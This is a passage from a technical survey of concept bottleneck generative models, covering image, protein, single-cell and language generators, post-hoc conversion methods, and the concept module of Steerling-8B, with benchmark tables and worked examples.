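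In a second check, the researchers changed two concepts in 50 generated samples and judged the results by eye. For the VAE on faces, they chose "male" and "smiling" because these are easy to see, and judged that the output matched the change in 87% of cases. In the classifier test, the same kind of model had scored only 14% for "male" and 19% for "smiling". That test used only images that lacked the concept to begin with, but this difference hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap. The classifier figures deserve more weight because they are based on far more images and don't depend on human judgment.

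Adding the concept layer barely changed image quality. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. On faces, FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. On birds, it went from 16.4 to 16.7 for StyleGAN2.

Ismail and colleagues then removed parts of the design from the GAN, one at a time:

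| Version | Average steering success |
|---|---|
| Full design | 25.6% |
| Without orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| Without unknown concepts | 16.5% |
| Without concept loss | 11.0% |

Without the unknown concepts, the FID also rose to 44.1. This is the clearest evidence that a generator needs them, and it probably understates the need, because the known concepts were still vectors that could hold extra detail. A strict bottleneck of eight plain numbers would have given the generator much less information.

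The researchers also trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with eight concepts, and a diffusion model on web images with 155 concepts for artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. They show sample pictures as evidence of steering in these larger models but don't report success rates.

### Reading and debugging a generator

A concept layer can also help people trace a model's mistakes to its training data. Ismail and colleagues planted two errors in the training data of a diffusion model. They swapped the labels of the painters Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, and added 1,000 pictures of cups with water in them, labeled "empty". When asked for an empty cup in Kinkade's style, the model drew a full cup in van Gogh's. Its concept values showed which concepts were active, so the researchers knew which labels to check. An ordinary text-to-image model fine-tuned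 on the same cups made the same mistake but gave no indication of which labels to check. The test was easy, though, because it involved four known concepts and two errors that the researchers had planted.

They also treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the ones most important to an image. But a concept with a high probability may not be important, because the later layers may make little use of its vector, just as a sign with a small weight matters little in the linear knee model. To find out how a concept affects the picture, one has to change it and look at the result, and most such changes did not produce the concept according to the classifier test.

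### Proteins

Proteins are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and biologists write them as strings of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. A masked model learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) added a concept layer to a masked protein language model in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, first released in 2024.

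The model has more than 700 known concepts, each represented by a single unit. They describe properties of the whole protein, such as its hydrophobicity (how strongly it repels water). As in the image generators, an unlabelled part encodes information the concepts don't capture, and an orthogonality loss discourages it from duplicating the concepts. The last layer computes a logit for each amino acid from both parts. Because this layer is linear, a biologist can look up how much each concept raises or lowers each amino acid's logit.

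A concept describes the whole protein chain, so its value enters the prediction at every position. To edit a protein, a user hides some of its amino acids, sets the concept to a new value, and has the model fill the gaps. Changing this one value can change many positions without changing all of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that raising hydrophobicity by 1 adds 1.1 to the logit of leucine, which repels water, and subtracts 1.0 from that of glutamate, which attracts it.

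| Position | Logits before (leucine, glutamate) | Logits after | Likelier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0, 2.0 | 2.1, 1.0 | Changes to leucine |
| 40 | 1.0, 6.0 | 2.1, 5.0 | Stays glutamate |

The edit multiplies the odds of leucine over glutamate by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8, at both positions. That is enough to change the letter at position 12 but not at position 40, where the surrounding chain makes glutamate much more likely, perhaps because the protein would not work without it. This effect reaches the output through the unlabelled part.

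A linear last step also makes mistakes easier to spot. Any biochemist would notice the error if leucine had a negative weight for hydrophobicity.

Ismail and colleagues trained versions with 24 million to 3 billion parameters, making them the largest concept bottleneck models at the time. They report that changing a concept value moved the intended property three times as far as the baselines did, and that perplexity was comparable to that of ordinary protein models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the hidden letters. A value of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely letters.

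The control result for proteins is easier to trust than the one for images, at least for some concepts. Hydrophobicity, unlike "smiling", can be computed with a simple formula from the amino acid sequence, so labels take almost no work to produce and checking an edit doesn't require a classifier. But properties that follow from the sequence are also among the easier ones to change, and a protein with the right calculated hydrophobicity may still fail to fold or to function in a cell.

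### What right angles guarantee

In the ablation, the orthogonality loss raised steering success by almost six points, but it guarantees something much weaker than independence between the known and unknown parts.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the unknown vector is the known one turned by a quarter circle, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$:

| Image | Known vector for "smiling" | Unknown vector | Cosine |
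|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| Serious face | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 0 |

The orthogonality loss is zero, its best possible value, even though the unknown vector carries all the information in the known one. The unknown vector's second number is enough to tell whether the face is smiling. If a user switches the serious face to "smiling", the known vector changes to (2, 1), but the unknown one stays at (−1, −2). The generator then receives one vector for a smiling face and one for a serious face, and it may well draw the serious face.

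When a model adds the known and unknown vectors together, keeping them at right angles ensures that the unknown vector doesn't change the sum's dot product with the known vector. For the smiling face, the sum is (1, 3), and its dot product with the known vector is $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 5$, the same as the known vector's dot product with itself. This guarantee is of little use in the image generators, because the layer joins the vectors end to end and later layers can read each one separately. The loss rules out an unknown vector that points the same way as a known one, but the unknown vector can still hold the same information in another form.

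A better test looks across many examples to see whether the two parts vary together. Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, made this change in a generator of gene activity in single cells. The aim was to predict how a particular cell would look after, say, a drug treatment it never received. Their penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between every concept value $\hat{c}_i$ and every unknown value $u_j$:

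$$L_{\text{cov}} = \sum_{i,j} \text{Cov}(\hat{c}_i, u_j)^2.$$

This catches the rotated copy, because the second unknown number is 2 for smiling faces and −2 for serious ones. They also made each concept a single number again instead of a vector, and gave the concept values to every layer of the decoder, not only the first.

The new design beat the 2024 one on all seven broad cell types in a test on immune cells with and without interferon, a signalling protein that cells release during infections. The score is the distance from the edited cells to the real treated cells, divided by the distance from the real treated cells to the closest group in the training data, so a score below 1 is better than simply picking that group. The new design scored below 1 on four types and the old one on only one. Tests on simulated cells suggested that plain numbers worked better than vectors on this kind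 of data, and that the covariance penalty helped further. But on a second dataset, an ordinary VAE without a concept layer, which received the concept labels as input, did about as well or slightly better on three of four cell types.

But zero covariance, like concept whitening, can leave information about a concept in the unknown values. Suppose an unknown value is equally likely to be −1 or 1 when a concept is absent, and equally likely to be −3 or 3 when it is present. Its average is 0 either way, so the covariance is zero, but its absolute value still shows whether the concept is present.

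Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) simulated this case in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*. Each of 150 simulated donors had a pattern of gene activity that became three times as strong in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. The model had to predict the ileum cells of 20 donors it had never seen, using their cells from elsewhere in the gut. They compared the covariance penalty with a kernel penalty, which measures whether cells with similar concept values also have similar unknown values. In the example with −1, 1, −3 and 3, if the similarity of two unknown values at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/4}$, the average similarity is 0.59 for cells that agree on the concept and 0.19 for cells that don't, so the kernel penalty detects the link.

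The table gives the median distance to the donor's own ileum cells, relative to the distance to other donors' ileum cells. A model that gets the tissue right but ignores the donor scores about 1.

| Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty failed at every weight, but it worked well in a matching simulation where the ileum shifted every donor's cells by the same amount, scoring 0.09 or better. With both penalties at a weight of 5, the model made large edits that landed far from any real cells.

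On real gut cells from people with inflammatory bowel disease, the covariance penalty scored 0.95 and both penalties together scored 0.41. Traeuble and colleagues ran each setting once and tested one cell type. The best weight was 0.5 in the simulation but 10 on the real cells, so anyone using the method on new data would have to find the weight by trial and would need real target cells to check it.

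### What the design cost at this stage

The first requirement was labels for every known concept, since a concept nobody had labelled could not be steered by name. Ismail and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by letting unlabelled images train the generator while the concept loss skips them. The GAN steered as well with labels on about 20% of the faces as with labels on all of them. If that result carries over to the 70,000 high-resolution faces and their eight concepts, training would need 112,000 labels instead of 560,000. The cell model also skips missing labels, but Andersson and colleagues note that it can only recombine concepts it was trained on, and new ones cannot be added afterwards.

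The generators also had to be trained from scratch. The 155-concept diffusion model took 240 hours on V100s, graphics processors that were already several years old. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a way to convert finished generators with less computation, gives a figure of 50 hours for StyleGAN2 with a concept layer. Ten days on one processor is modest, but these generators are small. Most of the computation goes into learning to generate images, so training from scratch repeats work already done for any good existing generator. If a model cost millions to train, almost no one except its developer could afford to retrain it.

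The third was engineering. The layer changes little between generators, but someone has to decide where to put it in each new kind, and its position determines how much of the output depends on it. The GAN needed an extra encoder, StyleGAN2 needed a different position for the layer, and the cell model needed a new decoder and a new penalty. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the 2024 models to measure how accurate their concept values were, so their comparison covers steering and image quality for those models but not concept accuracy.

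## Adding a concept layer to a generator that is already trained

To avoid training a generator from scratch, Kulkarni and colleagues freeze the weights of a trained one and train a small network that fits inside it. For StyleGAN2, this network has 1.64 million trainable parameters, compared with 24.77 million for the 2024 design that trains the generator and concept layer together. If conversion works, a few hours of computation could add readable concepts to any good public generator while preserving nearly all of its image quality. But the generator learned to produce images without these concepts, so it may not depend on them after the conversion either.

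### The concept bottleneck autoencoder

Kulkarni and colleagues cut the generator in two. The first part, $g_1$, turns random numbers $z$ into an intermediate state $w$, and the second part, $g_2$, turns $w$ into an image. Between them goes a concept bottleneck autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $E$ that turns $w$ into a concept vector $c$ and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the state from $c$:

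$$w = g_1(z), \qquad c = E(w), \qquad w' = D(c), \qquad x' = g_2(w').$$

Without the autoencoder, the generator would output $x = g_2(w)$. The vector $c$ has two logits for each yes-or-no concept (e.g. one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling") and 40 unlabelled numbers for whatever the named concepts don't cover.

Training changes only $E$ and $D$. It uses five losses with three purposes:

- Two reconstruction losses penalize differences between $w$ and $w'$ and between $x$ and $x'$, so that the converted generator draws nearly the same pictures as before.
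- A concept loss penalizes the encoder when its concept values disagree with the labels that a separate model $M$ assigns to the generated image.
- Two intervention losses prepare the autoencoder for edits. At each training step, a program picks a random concept and swaps its logits, so that (2.1, −0.7) becomes (−0.7, 2.1), then generates an image from the edited vector. One loss checks whether $M$ finds the changed concept in that image. The other passes the edited state through the encoder again and checks whether the concept values match the edit.

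The intervention losses also discourage the 40 unlabelled numbers from duplicating the named concepts. A swap doesn't change those numbers, so if they also encoded the smile, both losses would tend to rise.

This training needs no real photographs, since the generator supplies the images and $M$ labels them. But in most of the experiments, $M$ was a set of classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried CLIP, which needs only the names of the concepts.

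### Searching for an edit, and the concept controller

A user can edit an image by swapping a concept's logits, as in training. The second method searches for a small change $\delta$ to the intermediate state that makes the encoder report the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L_c\big(E(w+\delta),\, c^*\big) \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

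The generator then produces the image $g_2(w+\delta)$. Kulkarni and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and ran the search for 50 steps. They borrowed the technique from adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to mislead a classifier.

The same thing could happen here. Suppose an encoder computes the "smiling" logit as a weighted sum of 512 numbers, with weights of 0.2 or −0.2. Moving each number by 0.1 in the favourable direction raises the logit by $512 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 10.24$, enough to take the predicted probability of a smile from under 1% to over 99%. But whether the face smiles depends on how $g_2$ responds to the change, and the search does not use the image.

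The decoder plays no part in this search, so Kulkarni and colleagues also built a version without it. This concept controller is just an encoder trained only with the concept loss. The state passes from $g_1$ to $g_2$ as in the original generator, and the controller reads concepts from it and finds edits. The controller is closer to a probe that can also be used for steering, and they say it is not a concept bottleneck model.

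### Comparison with generators trained from the start

Kulkarni and colleagues measured steering as in the 2024 tests, with a separate classifier checking whether each concept appeared after they switched it on.

| Generator and method | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, concept layer from the start | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| GAN, autoencoder with swapped logits | 19.9% | 47.1% | 45.5% |
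| GAN, autoencoder with search | 45.1% | 59.9% | 58.3% |
| GAN, controller with search | 49.3% | 50.8% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion, concept layer from the start | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Diffusion, autoencoder with swapped logits | 25.8% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Diffusion, autoencoder with search | 37.3% | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Diffusion, controller with search | 45.4% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

The converted generators did better than those trained from scratch in every comparison except the GAN on birds with swapped logits. However, the figures for training from scratch come from the 2024 paper, which used different generators and different classifiers to judge them.

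Much of the advantage also depends on good labels. On high-resolution faces, the success rate of steering by swapping logits fell from 40.3% to 20.6% when CLIP supplied the labels instead of trained classifiers. Concept accuracy fell from 86.0% to 67.3%, where guessing would score about 50% because the concepts are evenly balanced. Adjusting CLIP with 128 labelled photographs raised concept accuracy to 76.1%, but steering success only to 21.5%.

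The next table compares cost and image quality for StyleGAN2 on faces. Lower FID is better.

| | From the start | Autoencoder | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time on one V100 | 50 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| FID of the ordinary generator | 9.0 | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| FID with the concept layer | 9.1 | 9.52 | – |
| FID after edits by search | – | 7.67 | 7.65 |

For a diffusion model, training time fell from 240 hours to 29.5 for the autoencoder and 8.3 for the controller. These savings apply to someone who already has a generator, since the figures exclude the time spent training it. Conversion also reduced image quality more. The FID rose by almost 1.9 points when images passed through the autoencoder, compared with 0.1 when the concept layer was there from the start. Edits by search avoid this loss because those images don't pass through the decoder.

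Online workers checked some of the edits to high-resolution faces, with about 100 images per concept and method. When the edits were made by swapping logits, the workers saw a smile in 77% of the images meant to show one, and a woman in 18% of the images meant to show one. The classifier's figures were 66% and 17%, so the automatic scores are roughly right for these two concepts. When the edits were made by search, the workers' figures rose to 79% for smiles and 42% for women.

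None of these scores measures side effects. As Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge, an edit that adds a smile could also change the hair colour. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) checked for side effects in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, using generators of small molecules and concepts such as "contains a four-membered ring". On all four of their concept lists, the controller recognised the concepts more accurately than a built-in concept layer did. But on the two lists of ten concepts, it switched a concept on only 19% and 20% of the time, against 32% for the built-in layer, though it left more of the other concepts unchanged. With 35 concepts, the two methods were about equally good at switching a concept on, and the controller was better at switching one off.

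Balaji and colleagues also tried to steer each molecule towards a complete combination of concepts found in the training data. The controller then switched on the target concept in 5–9% of cases, compared with 25–36% for the built-in layer, so its lead on images does not carry over to molecules. When a single concept was changed, neither method consistently beat an ordinary generator conditioned on labels, and the researchers suspect leakage.

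### Converting a language model into a text classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to convert pretrained language models into concept bottleneck models. The simpler one produces a classifier that sorts reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries into categories. ChatGPT proposes typical features of each category, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, giving 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A sentence-embedding model then scores each text's similarity to each concept.

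Sun and colleagues correct these scores using the right answer. If $S_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$ for text $x$, the corrected score is

$$S_i'(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and concept } i \text{ was proposed for the category of } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They fine-tune the language model to reproduce the corrected scores in a concept layer, then fit a linear last step with few non-zero weights. With RoBERTa as the language model, the accuracies were:

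| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original concept scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Corrected concept scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the classifier performs as well as an ordinary model, but individual labels can be wrong. For example, if a negative film review mentions "great chemistry between actors", the correction still sets that concept's score to zero because the concept is assigned to positive reviews. After correction, a text's category can be identified from which of its concepts have non-zero scores. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the concept labels encoding the category, much as species-wide labels do for birds.

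Online workers rated how well each concept matched the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. These ratings suggest that the concept names fit, but texts where the model misses a concept can't be found by rating only the strongest matches.

Deleting a concept gives some evidence that the classifier uses it. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced", 2,726 Yelp test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of them complained about prices.

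Scoring the concepts took 1.6 hours for each of the two largest datasets, which have 560,000 training texts each. Training then took about nine hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Labelling the concepts with Llama3-8B instead took more than eight hours for 1,000 texts from either dataset.

### Converting a language model that writes

The second version generates text and starts from Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The hidden state feeds two layers side by side, one with the concept values $c$ and one with unlabelled values $u$. A new linear last layer combines them into a logit for every possible next token:

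$$\ell = W_c\, c + W_u\, u.$$

The concepts are just the categories of each dataset, so there are between 2 and 14 of them, far fewer than in the classifier.

Since $u$ has the most influence on which words are chosen, the last layer could get the topic from $u$ without using $c$. Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training against a small linear classifier that takes $u$ as input. They train the unlabelled layer to minimise $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier assigns to category $k$. This pushes the classifier towards giving every category equal probability. With four categories, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give −0.17, and 25% each gives −1.39, the lowest possible value.

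To test steering, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to identify the text's category. Perplexity here measures how well the original Llama3-8B predicts the generated text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
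| Concept accuracy | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| – without adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| – without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| – without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| – ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. That fits the film reviews, but 52% on news is twice chance, and 21% on the encyclopedia is three times chance. The main result is still solid, since Bing and Shao (2026) reran the published Yelp model in *The Illusion of Control* and got the same 95%.

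The converted models had higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons across three base models. Sun and colleagues call the figures similar and point out that text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. This is a fair argument that the output is still readable, but on Yelp reviews the perplexity nearly doubled. The tests also cover only text in the style of the four datasets, so they can't show how much of Llama's general ability survives.

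Training used at most 100,000 texts per dataset and took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmful requests, harmless requests, harmful replies and harmless replies. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and 91% of the attempts to steer its replies succeeded.

### Does the generator use the concepts?

A converted model can identify a concept almost perfectly while its last layer gets much of the same information from somewhere else. The best evidence for this is the comparison with and without adversarial training. On news, the concept layer identified the topic equally well either way, but steering succeeded 85% of the time with adversarial training and 52% without it.

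*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between reading and steering in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP. Of its 65,536 units, 38.7% scored above average for how well a name fitted them, and 43.9% scored above average for steering. Only 18.8% scored above average on both, compared with about 17% expected if the two properties were unrelated. To address this, the researchers replace the least useful units with a concept autoencoder whose concepts are named.

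The ablation is less clear for image generators. Kulkarni and colleagues call both intervention losses crucial, but removing them made a large difference only with CLIP labels, where steering success fell from 20.6% to 6.5%. With labels from trained classifiers, it fell from 40.3% to 38.7%, so the decoder had learned to respond to the concepts almost as well without being trained on edits. Perhaps 40 unlabelled numbers leave too little room for a second copy of every concept, but the researchers did not test other sizes.

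In a converted GAN, everything that reaches $g_2$ passes through the concepts and the 40 unlabelled numbers, so the rest of the computation depends on them. But $g_1$ has already produced a state that leads to a smiling or a serious face before the layer translates that state into concepts and back. The layer can therefore explain how $g_2$ gets its input, but not how $g_1$ produced a state that leads to a smile.

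The diffusion model relies on the layer even less. Kulkarni and colleagues use it only for the last 400 of 1,000 noise levels, because noisier images are too hard to label, so the early steps bypass it. In both kinds of generator, the most successful edits come from search, which sends the changed state straight to $g_2$, skipping the concepts.

The language model's last layer is linear, so the direct effect of changing a concept value on each logit can be calculated exactly. It's less certain that $u$ is free of the same concept, because the adversarial classifier is linear and can miss information stored nonlinearly. Training also couldn't remove all information about the concept, since a layer that makes "quarterback" more likely than "senator" as the next word must hold some information about the topic. Gao and colleagues class such designs as intrinsically interpretable but say the designs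 trade some fidelity for capability.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, remove the unlabelled part altogether. They insert a fixed layer into a small sentence encoder. The layer replaces each internal vector $l$ with $M^{+}M\,l$, where the rows of $M$ are vectors for 100 concepts and $M^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which maps the concept values back to an internal vector. They then retrain the later layers to imitate the original model. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within 0.4 points of the original, but they did not test text generation.

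All information now passes through named concepts, but the names don't affect the output, as with the linear image classifiers built on random strings. $M^{+}M$ keeps the part of $l$ that lies in the span of the concept vectors and deletes the rest. In three dimensions, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) keep the first two numbers of $l$ and delete the third. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) do the same, though they could stand for two different concepts. The preserved accuracy therefore shows only that 100 directions are enough for these tasks.

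Search can also fail when nothing keeps the edited state close to those the generator was trained on. Bing and Shao attached a concept encoder to several language models and searched for concept values that the encoder's own classifiers would label as, for example, a negative review of a bar in the past tense. With a language model of about 1 billion parameters, the resulting text had 41.5% of the requested attributes, slightly below the 42.5% expected from guessing. Penalizing distance from the training values raised this to 52.9%. A small network that predicted the average concept values for each request reached 81.7%.

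They also found that a method can get a good steering score even when it fails. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier that Sun and colleagues had used gave the searched edits 91.6%, but the text had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text from a working method. A different classifier scored the same edits at 50%, no better than guessing. The first classifier tended to label garbled text as positive, so it gave the edits full marks whenever the request was for a positive review.

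Converting a trained generator partly meets Madsen and colleagues' condition that training should prepare a model for edits, because the autoencoder's intervention losses and the language model's adversarial training both prepare the new layer for them. But the image generator around the autoencoder stays frozen, and the language model has only a short round of fine-tuning to adapt. Madsen and colleagues instead train Steerling-8B with its concepts from the beginning.

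## How the language model Steerling-8B routes its output through concepts

Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B, published the model's weights on 23 February 2026 with an announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen and colleagues described the model in a technical report in June and posted a version on the preprint server arXiv in August. Outsiders can run the model and inspect its concept values with Guide Labs' software, *Steerling*, which needs about 18 GB of graphics memory, but the release does not include the training code.

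Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and it splits its internal representation into concepts before computing its output.

### Filling in masked words

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns by filling gaps. For each training text, a program picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$, and has the model predict the originals. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\tilde{x}$ the text with its gaps, the language-modelling loss is

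$$L_{LM} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

If the model gives two masked tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is $(0.69 + 2.30)/2 \approx 1.50$. To write new text, the model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps.

In a standard masked diffusion model, every token influences every other. Filling one gap changes the internal calculations for the whole text, so the model has to redo them at each step. An autoregressive model can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, because later tokens never affect them. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola et al., 2025) combines the two approaches by dividing the text into blocks. Tokens in the same block influence each other, but later blocks never affect earlier ones, so the model can store its calculations for each finished block. However, training needs two copies of every text, one with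 gaps and one without. *Causal Autoregressive Diffusion Language Model* (2026) puts the overhead at up to twice the memory and three times the training time.

Madsen and colleagues keep the blocks, each 64 tokens long, but train on only the copy with gaps. They call this causal diffusion and estimate that it needs half the training compute of block diffusion. Each block gets its own noise level, so one block may be nearly complete while the next is mostly masks. The earlier blocks usually contain gaps during training but are always complete during generation. This mismatch probably does little harm, since an earlier diffusion model trained on texts with gaps throughout could generate text block by block with little loss of quality.

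For benchmarks, Steerling-8B fills a block by running the network, keeping only the highest-confidence prediction, and repeating until no masks remain. Generating 64 tokens therefore takes 64 runs, as many as an autoregressive model would need.

### Why the model uses diffusion

One reason for choosing diffusion is the mask token. To measure how much a prompt word mattered, one compares the output with and without it, so the model needs a way to represent a missing word. Steerling-8B processed the mask in place of unknown words hundreds of billions of times, so it learned to treat the mask as missing information. A typical autoregressive model has no such token. It can be given a vector of zeros or a padding token instead, but it never learned to treat either as missing information.

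The other reason is that a concept such as "ranked-choice ballot counting" usually spans several words. A diffusion model predicts all the gaps in a block together, which Guide Labs' *Causal Diffusion Language Models* contrasts with the single-token steps of autoregressive models. The model can also express a concept anywhere in the block, instead of having to start with the next word.

The second reason is weaker in practice, because the benchmark procedure still fixes one token at a time and the concept module computes separate values for each position. The concept module also does not require diffusion, since Madsen and colleagues trained smaller autoregressive models with it. Diffusion is a convenient way to get a meaningful mask token, but they cite earlier work that gave models one through fine-tuning.

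### From the hidden state to concepts

Steerling-8B's main network is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. At each position, its 32 layers produce a hidden state $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes this vector straight to its output layer, which computes a logit for each possible next token. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the hidden state and the output layer.

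The module's known head, a small network, computes a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 concepts in Atlas, the library built for this model. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, three for every known one. The values don't have to add up to 1, so a passage about a disputed election can activate both "state elections" and "formal tone".

Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, $K_i$ for known concept $i$ and $U_j$ for unknown concept $j$. The module multiplies each vector by its concept value and adds up the results:

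$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums miss, and the output layer receives all three parts:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}, \qquad \bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\bar{h} = h$, so unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives the same vector it would without the module. Steerling-8B's output layer therefore receives the whole hidden state, divided into parts, whereas the knee model's last stage receives only ten numbers.

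An earlier, stricter design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passed only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output layer. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a trial model of about 1.5 billion parameters was clearly worse at predicting text without it.

Steerling-8B also saves parameters by building every unknown concept's vector as a mixture of the same 256 learned vectors. This takes about 27 million numbers, whereas storing a separate vector for each concept would take $101{,}196 \times 4{,}096$, or about 414 million. As a result, $\hat{u}$ can vary in at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, and the residual has to represent anything else that the known concepts miss. In a trial, sharing vectors this way lowered the concepts' share of the logits from about 90% to 80%.

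### Splitting a logit into named parts

The output layer is linear. It has a vector $W_y$ for each token $y$, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with $\bar{h}$. The logit therefore splits into the same three parts as the hidden state:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

The first part splits into one term per known concept, $k_i (K_i \cdot W_y)$, and the second splits in the same way. The product $K_i \cdot W_y$ is fixed once training ends, so only the concept value $k_i$ changes from one position to the next. For example, the concept "state elections" might always raise "ballot" four times as much as "clerk".

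Suppose an invented model has hidden states of two numbers and fills the gap in "The clerk counted every ___". The hidden state at the gap is (2.5, 1.0), and the output vectors are (2, 0.5) for "ballot" and (−0.5, 2) for "trout".

| Part | Value | Concept vector | Value × vector | Added to "ballot" | Added to "trout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State elections | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.60 | −0.90 |
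| Fishing | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Unknown concept | 0.6 | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | (2.5, 1.0) | 5.50 | 0.75 |

The logits differ by 4.75, which makes "ballot" about 116 times as likely as "trout". Setting "state elections" to 0 changes the logits to 1.90 and 1.65, which makes "ballot" only 1.3 times as likely. A user can work this out from the table without running the model again. The residual must keep its old value during such an edit. If the software recalculated it as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, the residual would include the deleted concept's contribution and the logits would not change.

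To explain a longer stretch of text, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions to the tokens the model wrote, and the software ranks concepts by their totals. If "state elections" added 3.6 to "ballot", 0.9 to "clerk" and 0.1 to "every", its total would be 4.6. This ranking can mislead, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A concept that added 3 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary would rank high without affecting the output. The 4.5-point difference between what "state elections" adds to "ballot" and to "trout" is therefore more informative than the 3.6 alone.

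### What the losses are for

The split always adds up, even if the concept values are nonsense, because the residual makes up any difference. Only training can give the concepts their meaning. Madsen and colleagues use three losses for this alongside the language-modelling loss and give all four a weight of 1:

$$L = L_{LM} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}.$$

The concept loss ties the known concepts to the Atlas labels. These labels apply to chunks of a few sentences, which are separate from the 64-token blocks, and they don't record which words express a concept. The model therefore combines its values for the masked tokens of a chunk into the probability that the concept is present at least once:

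$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

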